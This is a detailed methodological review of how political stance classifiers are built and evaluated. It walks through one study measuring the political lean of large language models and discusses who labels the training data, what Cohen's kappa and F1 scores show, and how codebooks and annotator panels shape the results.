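# Fine-tuned classifiers as the benchmark for political stance: who labels the data, and what Cohen's kappa can and cannot show

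## How a fine-tuned classifier comes to measure political stance

Stance detection is the task of identifying the position that a text takes on a stated target, such as a candidate, a law or a political claim. The position is usually labelled as agree, disagree or neutral. Political scientists and computer scientists use stance detection to study more text than they could read, such as millions of social media posts, years of newspaper articles or, more recently, the answers that large language models give to political questions. They usually label a small sample by hand, train a language model on it, and use the trained model, called a *stance classifier*, to label the rest. They then use a formula to turn the label counts into a score that indicates whether, for example, a newspaper or chatbot leans left or right.

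Researchers use some of the hand-made labels to teach the classifier what agreement and disagreement look like, and the rest to check how well it has learned. The people who assign the labels are *annotators*, and the annotators for one dataset form its *panel*. A panel can be as small as one or two of the study's own authors.

### What a stance is

A text's sentiment, meaning its positive or negative emotion, can easily differ from the political opinion it expresses, although researchers long used sentiment to measure opinion. Burnham (2023), in *Stance Detection*, gives the example "So excited to see Trump out of the White House!", which is cheerful in tone but hostile to Trump. "I'm voting for Joe Biden" has no emotional wording. It could come from an enthusiast or from a dejected progressive who regards Biden as the least bad option, but the intended vote is clear. Burnham therefore defines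 stance as how an individual would answer a proposition.

Stance is also narrower than ideology. *Structuring the Space of Perspectives* (2026) describes ideology as a stable overarching system, whereas a stance always has a particular target, such as border control or Donald Trump. To place a speaker on a left–right scale using stances, researchers have to add up stances on many targets, and someone has to decide which stances count as left.

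Some classifiers label whole texts as left, centre or right, without reference to a target. Volf and Simko (2025) used twelve existing datasets of this type in *Political Leaning and Politicalness Classification of Texts*. Seven of them take their labels from AllSides, a news site that rates the political leaning of media outlets, and in five of those seven, every article gets its outlet's rating.

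Researchers use the idea of *textual entailment* to turn stance into something a computer can classify. Under the definition Burnham uses, a text entails a hypothesis when a human reading the text would infer that the hypothesis is most likely true. Burnham gives the example of a tweet by Trump, "It's freezing and snowing in New York – we need global warming!", and concludes that it entails the hypothesis that Trump supports global warming. A reader who takes the tweet as a joke at the expense of climate scientists might well disagree, and the definition does not specify which reader's judgment counts.

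An annotator's background knowledge also affects the label. In a widely used dataset of tweets hand-labelled for stance towards Trump, one tweet that Burnham reads as favourable to the Spanish-language broadcaster Univision is labelled "against", while another, whose author promises to watch more Univision to support it, is labelled "neutral". Burnham's explanation is that some annotators knew of Trump's quarrel with the broadcaster and others apparently did not. In Burnham's own test data of tweets and sentences from congressional newsletters, annotators disagreed on 19.5% of the documents that mentioned Trump by name and 34.0% of those that did not.

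### Fine-tuning and testing

Fine-tuning starts with a language model that has gained a general command of the language by learning to predict missing words from their context in a large body of text. *Stay Tuned* (Griswold, Robbins and Pollard, 2025) describes how researchers then update the model's parameters on a classification task. For each labelled text, the model calculates a probability for every possible label, and the training program adjusts the parameters slightly to make the annotator's label more probable. After several passes through the labelled texts, the model can assign labels to unlabelled ones. This process does not check whether the annotator was right, so if the annotator consistently marked lukewarm approval as agreement, the classifier will tend to do the same.

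Because the model has already been trained on a large body of text, fine-tuning it requires only a modest number of labeled examples. Burnham suggests at least 1,000 to 2,000 texts, spread evenly over the labels.

The model learns from a *training set* of labelled texts. Researchers then test it on a separate set of labelled texts, the *test set*, because a model may do well on texts it has already processed but poorly on new ones. Many studies also set aside a validation set to monitor training. The final human labels used to train or score the classifier are the *gold standard*. When annotators differ, some researchers average their scores, as Griswold and colleagues did after two people scored each tweet between −1 and 1. Others talk through each disagreement until one label remains. They usually report Cohen's kappa for the labels before discussion, which measures the agreement between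 two annotators beyond what their label frequencies would produce by chance.

The usual grade for a classifier is the *F1 score*, which combines two quantities. Take the label "disagree". *Precision* is the share of the classifier's "disagree" labels that match the gold standard. *Recall* is the share of the gold standard's "disagree" texts that the classifier found. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

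F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low when either one is low. A classifier that labels a text "disagree" only in obvious cases might have a precision of 1.0 and a recall of 0.1. The ordinary average would be 0.55, but the F1 is 0.18. The *macro F1* is the plain average of the F1 scores for all the labels, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. In Burnham's test on tweets about Trump, a classifier using only word counts reached an F1 of 0.67, and a language model adapted to political tweets and then fine-tuned reached 0.80.

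An F1 score applies to texts like those in the test set, and it can be much lower on other texts. Volf and Simko tested a left-right classifier that its makers had trained on short political statements written by GPT-4. It scored 99 out of 100 on statements from the same collection and 43 on a collection of news articles, where random guessing would get about 50. Even on the right kind of text, a high F1 only means that the classifier reproduces the gold standard, so when the annotators and the classifier make the same mistake, it counts as correct.

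### From 89 statements to 88,110 answers

Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Only a Little to the Left*, describe such a procedure in enough detail to follow it from the first label to the final score. They wanted to know whether large language models lean left or right when they respond to political statements in free text, as they do in ordinary use, rather than by picking a number or a letter. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) addresses the same question by comparing models with political parties through votes on parliamentary motions. Faulborn and colleagues needed a classifier because they measured stance in free text.

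The 11 models were versions of Falcon, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, plus GPT-3.5 Turbo and the June 2023 version of GPT-4. As of late 2026, all of them are several generations old, so their scores are a poor guide to the chatbots people use now. The study is worth examining closely for its procedure, which is much less dated than the models.

Faulborn and colleagues took 89 political statements from the Political Compass Test, a popular online questionnaire, and from the joint questionnaire of the European Values Study and the World Values Survey, two long-running academic surveys. They distrust the Political Compass Test, which has little documentation and includes a statement about astrology, but they used it to allow comparison with earlier studies that had relied on it.

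Two of the authors labeled each statement by whether agreeing with it reflects the left or the right, and by whether it concerns economic or cultural issues. Their kappa was 0.77 for left and right, and 0.76 for economic and cultural. They disagreed on some statements, and the paper does not explain how they settled those. The scheme also had no middle option, so they had to choose a side even when a statement could fit either. For example, one statement approves of a strong leader who need not bother with parliament and elections, and there have been strongmen on both the left and the right.

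GPT-4 then rewrote every statement twice, once in different words with the same meaning and once with the meaning reversed to express the opposite political side. The reversed statements were meant to catch models that agree with everything. Their scoring swaps "agree" and "disagree", so if a model has no consistent position and endorses both a statement and its opposite, the two answers cancel out. One author checked all 178 rewrites and found two failures, which GPT-4 corrected on a second attempt.

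The team put ten prefixes in front of the statements, including "Give your opinion on the provided statement", a request to judge whether the statement was true, and no prefix. Three wordings and ten prefixes make 30 versions of each statement. Running each version three times on 11 models produced 88,110 answers to the 89 statements.

One of the ten prefixes asked for a number from 1 to 5, and a rule converted the bare numbers into labels: 1 and 2 became "disagree", 3 became "neutral", and 4 and 5 became "agree". To train a classifier for the remaining answers, which were prose, Faulborn and colleagues drew four answers at random from each of the 330 combinations of model and prompt version. This gave 1,320 answers, about 1.5% of the total, and one author labelled all of them as agree, disagree, neutral or unrelated.

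The distinction between the last two labels is easy to overlook, but it affects the later arithmetic. *A Social Media Analysis of Discourse on the Israel–Palestine Conflict on Telegram* (2026) repeats a warning by the researchers Küçük and Can that a text with no detectable stance doesn't necessarily have a neutral author, since the text may just contain no information about the author's stance. Faulborn and colleagues' two labels allow for a similar distinction.

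For the test set, two authors independently labelled another 264 answers. Their kappa was 0.68, lower than for the statements. They discussed each answer they had labelled differently until they agreed on a label, and the agreed labels became the gold standard.

### Choosing the classifier and discarding a third of the answers

Faulborn and colleagues had hoped to avoid most of this labelling, so they first tried a *zero-shot* classifier, which receives no labelled examples of the task. They used BART-Large, a language model already trained on a large general collection of entailment examples. Feng and colleagues had used the same approach in a 2023 study of political bias. Such a classifier takes a text and a hypothesis, such as "The author of this text supports Trump", and calculates the probability that the text entails the hypothesis. Switching to a new topic only requires a new hypothesis.

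Before fine-tuning, the model did badly on the 264 test answers. Fine-tuning on the 1,320 labelled answers roughly doubled the macro F1, to 0.93, and put about five times as many answers above the required confidence level. The training took less than an hour on a single graphics processor.

That was a good reason to reject this particular classifier, but it is weak evidence against zero-shot classification in general. Burnham recommends entailment classifiers as a sensible default and found that their quality depends heavily on size. Three versions of one model, DeBERTaV3, scored 0.15, 0.40 and 0.65 from smallest to largest, on a correlation scale where 0 means no relation to the human labels and 1 means a perfect match. The largest, with no training on the topic, did about as well as models fine-tuned on it.

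Fine-tuning does not always help. Griswold and colleagues tuned two mid-sized models on 200 hand-scored tweets per candidate and found no statistically significant improvement, although the same tweets did improve GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Chae and Davidson compared ten models in *Large Language Models for Text Classification* and concluded that the largest generally predict best, even with little or no training data, while smaller fine-tuned models remain competitive because they are cheap and fairly accurate. Researchers now often use a large model as an LLM judge. For example, *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) prompts one to label texts as "support", "oppose" or "neutral".

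Faulborn and colleagues calculated the macro F1 of 0.93 only on answers that the classifier labelled with a probability of at least 0.9. They treat this probability as the classifier's confidence, and they applied the same threshold to their full data, which removed about a third of it. Their table of results for each label lists 55 answers with the gold label "agree", 39 with "disagree", 46 with "neutral" and 42 with "unrelated", a total of 182, although the test set contained 264. The missing 82 answers are 31% of the test set, close to the share removed from the full data, so they are almost certainly the ones on which the classifier's confidence was below 0.9.

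The precision and recall in that table imply that the classifier matched the gold standard on 170 of the 182 answers, or 93%. If it were right on 60% of the other 82, its accuracy on the whole test set would be 83%. The 60% is a guess for illustration, but measured accuracy will nearly always be higher on the answers that pass the threshold than on all of them.

Using a threshold is defensible because it keeps labels that were close to a coin toss out of the bias score. The paper applied the same cut to the data as to the test, so the 0.93 describes the kind of answers that entered its results. But the discarded answers are unlikely to be a random third. Hedged, rambling or two-sided answers are presumably the hardest for the classifier, and I would expect two annotators to differ on them too, though the paper does not report whether the human disagreements and the low-confidence answers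 overlapped.

Base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions, had more answers excluded than the other models because many of their answers fell below the threshold or were labeled "unrelated". The estimates for base models are therefore less certain.

### From labels to a bias score

For each model, the formula treats left-wing and right-wing statements separately. Let A be the number of answers that agree with the statements of one side, D the number that disagree and N the number that are neutral. The bias with respect to that side is the share of agreement minus the share of disagreement:

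Bias = A / (A + D + N) − D / (A + D + N)

The total score is half the difference between the two sides:

Score = (Bias on right-wing statements − Bias on left-wing statements) / 2

The score runs from −1 to 1, with negative values for a left-wing lean and positive values for a right-wing one. Faulborn and colleagues calculate it separately for the economic and cultural statements.

An "agree" moves the score towards the statement's side, and a "disagree" moves it away. A "neutral" adds to neither count but increases the total by which both are divided, so it moves the score towards zero. An "unrelated" answer is excluded, as is any answer below the confidence threshold. Relabelling some "neutral" answers as "unrelated" would therefore make a model look more partisan even if the numbers of agreements and disagreements stayed the same.

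The measured stance can depend heavily on how annotators read lukewarm answers, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a model gives 100 valid answers to left-wing statements and 100 to right-wing ones, and two classifiers, each trained on a different annotator's labels, classify them. The annotator who labeled the data for classifier 2 tends to read mild approval of a left-wing statement as agreement, and mild doubt about a right-wing one as disagreement.

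| Classifier and statements | Agree | Disagree | Neutral | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier 1, left-wing | 50 | 20 | 30 | 0.30 |
| Classifier 1, right-wing | 30 | 40 | 30 | −0.10 |
| Classifier 2, left-wing | 60 | 20 | 20 | 0.40 |
| Classifier 2, right-wing | 30 | 50 | 20 | −0.20 |

Classifier 1 gives the model a score of −0.20 and classifier 2 gives it −0.30. The classifiers differ on 20 of the 200 answers, and the model's apparent lean to the left is 50% larger with classifier 2.

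Errors that fall equally on left-wing and right-wing statements do not change the score. If a classifier turned ten neutral answers into "disagree" on each side, both biases would fall by 0.10, and the difference between them would stay the same. The precision and recall in the table of results imply that the classifier assigned "disagree" to 44 of the 182 test answers, where the gold standard had 39, and "agree" to 51, where the gold standard had 55. Faulborn and colleagues do not break the errors down by the side of the statement, so readers cannot tell whether this slight tilt towards "disagree" falls equally on both sides. If the annotators themselves had a tilt that depended on the side, comparing the classifier with their gold standard would not reveal it.

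The labels on the statements affect the result even more, because each of the 89 statements accounts for 990 answers, 90 from each model. If the two authors had put a statement on the other side, all 990 answers would have moved to the other half of the formula.

With this measure, Faulborn and colleagues found no model that was clearly right-wing. Instruction-tuned models scored further left than their base versions, and GPT-4 scored close to the centre. They also found that the Political Compass Test exaggerated the lean of some models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, and that the prefix alone could determine whether a base model appeared left-wing or right-wing. They resampled the data 10,000 times to calculate 95% confidence intervals, which show how much the score might vary with a different sample of answers. These intervals treat the labels as fixed, so they exclude uncertainty from the choice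 of annotators.

### The people behind the labels

The paper describes the two authors who labelled the statements as fluent English speakers, one with a bachelor's degree in political science and the other with one in cognitive science. It identifies the person who labelled the 1,320 training answers and the two people who labelled the 264 test answers only as authors. It does not give any labeller's age, gender, nationality or political views, and it does not reproduce any written instructions for labelling the answers.

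It is also unclear whether the same people did more than one of these jobs. If the author who labelled the training set also helped settle the test set labels, the F1 score partly measures how well the classifier imitates that author's judgement. A separate pair of annotators would have made the test harder. Because Faulborn and colleagues have published their code and data, another panel could still label the same answers and recalculate the scores.

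The bias score depends on the classifier, which had to label the prose answers to nine of the ten prefixes, about 79,000 in all. The classifier is based on 1,320 labels from one person, about one for every sixty of those answers. The evidence that it works comes from 264 labels from two people. Whether an answer counts as left or right depends on two people's reading of 89 statements. All the annotators were among the paper's five authors, so between two and five people decided what agreement, neutrality, left and right would mean for 88,110 answers.

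## Deciding what a stance label should record

Suppose an annotator has to label the sentence "Republicans say many immigrants are crossing our borders" for its stance on immigration. Taken literally, the sentence describes a trend and contains no demand, so the label should be "no stance". An annotator who considers what the speakers meant would probably choose "against", because Republican politicians generally want less immigration. If the label should record how readers interpret the sentence, it needs more than one annotator, because some readers will hear a complaint and others a statement of fact.

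Researchers can reasonably measure any of these, but they have to pick one before they recruit annotators. The choice determines who is qualified to label the data, and whether two annotators who give different labels have made a mistake.

### The words, the author or the reader

When the label records only what the words state, any careful reader can assign it after some training, and the annotators' own politics should matter little. The researchers write the rules in a *codebook*, which the annotators follow. If two annotators disagree, either one has misapplied a rule or the codebook has a gap, so the researchers correct the label or revise the codebook.

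Labelling what the author meant takes more knowledge. An annotator may need to know who is speaking, what that party usually wants and what people were arguing about that week. In principle there is a right answer, because someone could ask the author. Disagreement between annotators therefore still suggests an error, though missing information may be the cause. Chatbot answers are harder to label this way because the model's position may change with the prompt, as Faulborn and colleagues found with base models.

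If the label records readers' interpretations, the annotators have to come from the audience the researchers want to study. Experts may be the wrong annotators because they notice hints that most readers miss. Different labels for the same text can all be correct, and the spread of labels is part of the result.

Van der Velden, Loecherbach and colleagues (2025), in *Whose truth is it anyway?*, recommend choosing what a stance label records according to the purpose of the study. Researchers who compare news outlets for political bias need one definition of stance and annotators thoroughly trained to apply it. Researchers who study how news affects voters need to know how voters understood it, so a single correct label would hinder their work.

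*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes *prescriptive* annotation, in which everyone has to apply one written standard, from *descriptive* annotation, in which researchers want each annotator's own view. The study compared the two by randomly splitting 60 annotators into three groups of 20, who all labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The first group answered whether they personally felt that a post was hateful. The second used detailed guidelines to decide whether it met the criteria for hate speech. The third was also asked to apply "the criteria", but had only a short definition.

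Agreement was high in the group with detailed guidelines, where Fleiss' kappa, a measure similar to Cohen's kappa but for more than two annotators, was 0.78. It was 0.20 in the group that went by personal feeling and 0.15 in the group with the short definition. These two groups disagreed about equally often and on similar posts, so people with the short definition were probably still using their own judgement. The same could happen in stance research if a codebook defines each label in only a sentence or two.

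The 0.78 shows that 20 people can learn to apply one standard, but someone still has to choose the standard, and annotators can agree perfectly while applying a bad one. The descriptive approach is hard to carry out because a fair picture of a population's views takes dozens or even hundreds of annotators per text. Röttger and colleagues mention a project that collected labels from 641 people, but for only 15 texts.

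Some codebooks mix the approaches. The guidelines for *TruthStance* (2026), a dataset of conversations on Donald Trump's social network Truth Social, require annotators to use only the content of the post and the comment. In ambiguous cases, annotators choose the label that best fits the comment's "overall argumentative intent", but they are also told to label vague replies "neutral". Two annotators could therefore follow the guidelines and still label the same vague reply differently.

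When a label records what an author meant, researchers can sometimes check it by asking the author. Joseph, Shugars and colleagues (2021), in *(Mis)alignment Between Stance Expressed in Social Media Data and Public Opinion Surveys*, did this with 1,129 Americans who had answered surveys and supplied their Twitter handles. Five of the researchers labelled 1,372 of these people's tweets, with two annotators per tweet, as for, against or neutral towards Trump, lockdowns, face masks or COVID-19 vaccines. They also recorded their confidence, and chose "very confident" only when the tweet stated a stance explicitly.

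When both annotators were very confident, they agreed on almost every tweet. For 61% of the lockdown tweets, neither annotator was very confident, and Krippendorff's alpha on those tweets was only 0.40. Alpha corrects for chance agreement, and a value of 1 means perfect agreement. Some of the difficult tweets came from parents who were worn out by homeschooling but may well have still supported the lockdowns.

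Excluding neutral cases, more than 90% of the people whom the annotators labelled as for Trump, or as against masks, vaccines or lockdowns, had given matching survey answers. But the annotators identified almost none of the people whose survey answers were neutral. The survey categories may partly explain this, because Joseph and colleagues counted people who were "somewhat likely" to get a vaccine as neutral, and most readers would call them mildly in favour.

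### What people infer when no position is stated

A text is *underspecified* if it raises an issue without stating a position, so the reader has to infer one. Van der Velden and colleagues ran an experiment to see how often people infer a position and whether their politics affect the result. About 2,000 people took part in the Netherlands in May 2022 through the voting-advice organisation Kieskompas, and about 2,000 in the United States in January 2023 through Prolific, a website that recruits people for studies. Both groups were volunteers, so neither was a random sample of the public.

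Participants read short statements on four issues and chose the speaker's position: in favour, against, no stance or don't know. The experimenters randomly varied whether the speaker was a named party or "X", and whether the sentence was explicit or underspecified. This was the American pair on immigration:

- Explicit: "Republicans say immigration should be made more difficult."
- Underspecified: "Republicans say many immigrants are crossing our borders."

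On the other issues, the underspecified sentence called for a change without giving its direction. In one, for example, the Democrats wanted a tax system that works "differently".

Van der Velden and colleagues scored the answers in two ways. Under their *strict* definition, a stance requires both a change and a direction, so the only right answer to an underspecified sentence is "no stance". Their *lenient* definition lets annotators use context and prior knowledge, and it accepts either "in favour" or "against" for three of the four underspecified sentences (all but the one on immigration). Because either direction counts, the lenient score does not test whether people inferred the party's actual position.

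They preregistered only the strict scoring, in the plan they published for the Dutch study. They added the lenient scoring later and did not preregister the American study, which was a replication. The lenient and American results therefore deserve somewhat less weight.

Nearly everyone gave the expected answer to the explicit sentences. The answer key lists "against" for the fourth explicit sentence, which fits the Dutch wording, about the harm done by EU membership, but not the American wording, about considering a military build-up in the Pacific. This is probably an error in the write-up, since so many answers matched.

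The experimenters also measured *ideological distance*, the gap between a participant's own place on a left–right scale and the party's. It had no meaningful overall effect on accuracy in either country, and the Dutch coefficient under strict scoring was 0.002. They also found no ideological bias using three other measures of participants' politics, including whether they had voted for the party.

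Participants inferred a stance much more often from the underspecified sentences. About 85% did so when they saw the party's name, and about 80% when they saw "X". These figures are rough. They come from an exploratory analysis, and the paper does not give the country or the scoring rule behind them. They are also hard to reconcile with the Dutch estimates under strict scoring, in which roughly 30% to 40% of answers to underspecified sentences were the correct one, "no stance".

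Most of the inferred stances were "against", and the question may have encouraged this. As the paper quotes it, the question asked for the speaker's position without naming a proposition to be for or against. A party that wants a different nitrogen policy could therefore be labelled "against" because it opposes the current one.

Ideological distance had small effects on the underspecified sentences, but they differed by country. Under strict scoring, Dutch accuracy rose from about 0.3 among people close to the party to about 0.4 among those furthest away. Under lenient scoring, American accuracy fell by about five percentage points over the same range. Van der Velden and colleagues had predicted a fall, so only the American result fits. At one point, however, they describe the directions the other way round. They had also predicted that distant participants would be more likely to infer a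 stance. Under lenient scoring, distant Dutch participants were more likely to do so, and distant Americans were less likely.

Van der Velden and colleagues' last prediction about annotators was that politically knowledgeable people would infer more stances because they know what the parties usually want, but the tests did not support it. In the descriptive results, Americans with less political knowledge gave the expected answer more often, while in the Netherlands people with more knowledge did. Yet in the discussion they write of "a clear effect of political knowledge" on underspecified sentences. The idea is plausible, since someone who does not know where a party stands has little to infer from, but this experiment does not establish it.

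They also conclude that a politically lopsided team of annotators could produce a biased gold standard. Some other studies have found that annotators' politics affect their labels, but this experiment adds little support because it found no main effect and small interactions in opposite directions. It does show convincingly that people agree on explicit sentences and fill in what is missing from vague ones. Van der Velden and colleagues call differing but defensible readings of a vague sentence *valid disagreement*, one of four categories in a scheme relating agreement to ground truth.

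Hiding the party's name (*masking*) had mixed results. It did not reduce the effect of ideological distance in either country, and it reduced the effect of political knowledge only among the Dutch and only under lenient scoring. In the exploratory analysis, underspecified wording lowered the chance of a correct answer by 45 percentage points when the party's name was visible and by 30 when it was hidden. The effect of masking was less clear for immigration. The masked sentence about immigrants crossing the border was the only underspecified one that people mostly read as neutral, but in the separate analysis of that issue, masking increased the number of stances people inferred.

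### Party names

An older experiment gives cleaner evidence that a party's name can change a label. Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer (2017), in *The Impact of Party Cues on Manual Coding of Political Texts*, gave ten annotators 200 statements on immigration from Austrian election manifestos. They removed the original party names and attached new ones at random, leaving some statements with no name. An annotator might therefore see a statement from a Green manifesto, "We stand for a modern and objective immigration policy", attributed to the far-right Freedom Party.

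Annotators were more likely to label a statement pro-immigration when it carried the Greens' name and anti-immigration when it carried the Freedom Party's. The Freedom Party result appears the wrong way round in the published abstract, but the coefficients in Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer's online appendix are clearly negative. The names of the two large centrist parties had no effect, perhaps because they gave annotators less idea of what to expect on immigration.

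Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer suggest that annotators rely on the party's name when a statement is ambiguous. That would fit the Dutch and American results, but none of the interactions between ambiguity and party name in the appendix is statistically significant.

This matters most when researchers want to compare the parties. If annotators label vague Green statements as pro-immigration because they know the Greens, the party will appear pro-immigration whatever its manifesto contains. Seeing a newspaper's name, or the name of the company behind a chatbot, could bias annotators in the same way.

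Large language models can have the same problem when researchers use them as annotators. Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2025), in *LLMs as annotators*, gave the Austrian statements to two versions of ChatGPT and two of Llama, all now old. The Greens' name raised the probability of a "positive" label by 13.9 percentage points, and the Freedom Party's name raised the probability of a "negative" label by 17.2 points. Unlike the human annotators, the models also responded to the names of the centrist parties. Telling the models to ignore the party did not remove the effect. When Vallejo Vera and Driggers repeated the test with statements on less divisive topics, they found no systematic differences between the parties, so the problem may be limited to issues on which parties have strong reputations.

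### How much context to show

A party's name is only one kind of context. Kenneth Joseph, who led the survey comparison, had earlier tested several others in *ConStance* (Joseph, Friedland and colleagues, 2017). He and his colleagues paid online workers to judge whether the people who wrote 562 tweets from the 2016 US presidential campaign supported Trump or Hillary Clinton. The workers gave each tweet at least three labels in each of six conditions. In one condition they saw only the tweet, and in the others they also saw some information about its author.

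Whether a label is correct depends on how stance is defined. Joseph and colleagues treated stance as a stable property of the person, which a tweet may or may not reveal. One of their examples is "Settling in for #debatenight Hoping to hear an adult conversation". The words express no stance, but the writer's profile names Clinton among her interests, so under this definition the label "neutral" is an error.

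The team trained a separate classifier on the majority labels from each condition. They tested each classifier on 318 other users, whose stances they had determined themselves from all available information, including full timelines and voter registration records. In the table, agreement is the average share of labels that match the majority label for the same tweet.

| What annotators saw besides the tweet | Agreement | F1 of the classifier |
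|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.84 | 0.61 |
| Author's name and picture | 0.83 | 0.68 |
| Name, picture and profile description | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| Two previous tweets | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| Two previous political tweets | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| Party registration | 0.88 | 0.68 |
| All six conditions combined | 0.77 | 0.71 |

Annotators within each condition agreed fairly well with each other, but the majority labels from all six conditions matched for only 43% of the tweets.

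With little or no context, annotators tended to choose "neutral" for people who did support a candidate. Those who saw the person's party registration erred the other way, finding support where there was no sign of it. Joseph and colleagues examined 90 tweets whose labels differed between conditions and found that annotators who had seen the party were often wrong because they paid too little attention to the text. This problem did not show up in the agreement figures, which rose as much with party registration as with previous political tweets.

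They also built a statistical model, called ConStance, that estimates how each kind of context and each annotator distorts the labels, and corrects for both. The resulting classifier reached an F1 of 0.77, higher than any in the table. But few projects can afford to collect six sets of labels, so most will have to choose one amount of context in advance.

### Writing the codebook

The codebook should first state the target as a proposition that a text can support or oppose. "Immigration" is too loose. With "the government should reduce immigration", annotators at least know what "agree" means, and someone who only wants a different immigration policy hasn't agreed with the proposition. The codebook should also state whether the label records the literal wording, the author's meaning or the reader's impression.

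**Hedged answers** need their own rule because language models produce so many of them. *IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) studied texts that models wrote on request about 212 political issues. It used five stance labels: only pro, mostly pro, neutral or ambivalent, mostly con, and only con. "Mostly" covers a text that overwhelmingly favours one side but briefly mentions the other, such as one that praises capitalism and concedes that it has some risks. A refusal to write the text gets a sixth label.

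Two authors applied these labels to 500 texts and disagreed on only 14, so the rule worked well, at least for people who knew the project. They labelled 119 texts, almost a quarter, as "mostly" one side. A codebook that counted those texts as neutral would have raised the neutral share from 19% to 42%. The model that Röttger and colleagues chose as their classifier made the distinction less reliably. Its macro F1 was 0.77 with all the labels and 0.88 after they merged "only" with "mostly". Keeping the labels separate at first is still worthwhile, because researchers can merge them later but cannot split a merged label without labelling the texts again.

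**An "unclear" label** separates texts whose position the annotator can't determine from texts that take a balanced position. Annotators easily confuse the two. In the survey comparison, Joseph and colleagues found that annotators had mostly used "neutral" for tweets with no sign of a stance. *Mawqif-XT* (2026), a dataset of Arabic tweets, had three annotators label each author's intended stance from explicit and implicit evidence. About 66% of their disagreements were over whether a tweet had a stance at all ("none" versus "favor" or "against").

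Leaving out unclear answers makes a lean look larger, as leaving out "unrelated" answers does in the formula of Faulborn and colleagues. If 40 answers to left-wing statements agree, 20 disagree, 20 are balanced and 20 are unclear, the bias is 0.25 without the unclear answers and 0.20 if they count as neutral. Researchers should decide how to treat unclear answers before they see the results.

An annotator may also have a good guess but not be sure. Annotators for *SCRum-9* (2025), a multilingual dataset of replies to rumours, recorded the most likely stance, their confidence in it and, optionally, a second choice. This takes longer, but annotators don't have to force a doubtful case into either "unclear" or a firm label.

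Masking, which means hiding the name of the party, newspaper or chatbot that produced the text, makes most sense when the label should record only the words. The target should stay visible, because annotators can't label a stance towards Trump if his name is hidden. A prompt can also reveal which model wrote the answer, as with one of the ten prefixes in the study by Faulborn and colleagues, which addressed the chatbot by name. In a study of readers, the source's name should stay if readers would normally see it. When the label should record the author's meaning, the name is useful evidence, but it makes comparisons between parties circular, as described above.

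The same choice should determine how much context annotators see. An answer such as "I agree completely" can't be interpreted without the statement it responds to, so annotators need that statement even under a strict definition. Beyond that, they should usually see the same material as the classifier. If they rely on a profile page that the classifier never receives, some training labels will be unpredictable from its input, and some of its "errors" in testing will be cases it lacked the information to get right.

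Researchers who cannot choose between the literal and the implied meaning can record both. The annotators for *Surfacing the Unsaid* (2026), a Chinese dataset about emotion in dialogue, gave each utterance one label for what the wording directly expressed and another for what it implied in context. The same approach would work for stance. "Many immigrants are crossing our borders" could get "no stance" for its wording and "against" for its implication. Researchers could then calculate the bias score from each set of labels to see how much of the score depends on inference.

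## Who does the labelling: authors, students, experts and crowd workers

Researchers often label political texts themselves or have their students or colleagues do it. Others hire *crowd workers*, who do short paid tasks through websites such as Prolific or Amazon's Mechanical Turk. If papers describe the annotators at all, they usually mention occupation or education.

### Five recent panels

The five studies below are a selection from 2025 and 2026, not a survey of the field. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, two annotators labelled 200 web documents for their stance on eight policy issues, such as migration and welfare. Mohanty, Sabadyn and colleagues (2026), in *A Longitudinal, Multinational, and Multilingual Corpus of News Coverage*, used a language model to label stances in news about the Russo-Ukrainian war and had two people label 150 passages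 to check it. Zhang, Niu and Zhang (2026), in *TikStance*, collected labels for 161 TikTok videos about Donald Trump, Joe Biden and Kamala Harris, and for 13,876 comments on them. Lia, Roy Dipta and colleagues (2025), in *Read Between the Lines*, labelled 200 Bangla news articles as government-leaning, government-critical or neutral.

In the fifth study, *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) asked whether comments on German parties' TikTok accounts were hostile to immigrants. Hostility is related to stance, but a person can want less immigration without insulting immigrants.

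| Study | Annotators | Personal details given | Agreement | Who settled disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* | A master's student in data science and business analytics, and one of the authors | Proficient in English; no age, race or politics | Mean kappa 0.655 (0.483 to 0.887 by issue) | The annotator with more experience in political science |
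| Mohanty and colleagues | Two people | Native proficiency in English | Kappa 0.770 | Nobody needed to: each annotator was compared with the model separately |
| Zhang and colleagues | Twelve people with at least a bachelor's degree, in fixed groups of three | Working English, familiar with social media; no age, race or politics | Alpha 0.722 to 0.743 by politician | Two out of three, after a second round of labelling |
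| Lia and colleagues | Three graduate students from different academic backgrounds | Native speakers who followed Bangladeshi news; no age, race or politics | Kappa 0.574 between two of them | The third student, after discussion |
| Hakimi and colleagues | Six crowd workers: three full-time employees, one part-time, one unemployed, one not in paid work | Aged 19 to 60; four women, two men; five White, one Asian; politics unknown | Alpha 0.49 on 200 comments, 0.43 on another 950 | Majority vote |

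Hakimi and colleagues give the fullest description of their workers. They list as a limitation that they did not screen these workers for political orientation, which may well affect how a person reads a comment about immigrants.

The agreement figures should not be used to rank the studies, because the texts, the labels and the stage at which the researchers measured agreement all differ. Zhang and colleagues sent items back to the annotators when their labels differed and calculated alpha after this second round, so agreement on the original labels was presumably lower. Lia and colleagues measured agreement before the third student stepped in.

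The total number of annotators can also be misleading, because few of them may label any one item. Twelve people worked on TikStance, but only three labelled any one item. In the German study, several workers labelled each of the 1,200 comments used for evaluation, but each of the 3,800 training comments had a label from only one worker. Each training example in the study by Faulborn and colleagues also had a label from only one person.

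### Letting the senior annotator decide

Suppose two people label the same texts and the more experienced one settles their disagreements. Whether or not they agree at first, the gold standard will contain the senior annotator's label, except where the junior annotator persuaded the senior one to change it.

*What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* used this rule, with an author as the senior annotator. The student annotator worked for 22 hours at 15 euros an hour. The resulting kappa helps show how often another reader would choose the same labels, but the student may have had little or no effect on the gold standard. Two language models later reached a macro F1 of 0.81 against it, a score that largely measures how well they reproduced one author's reading.

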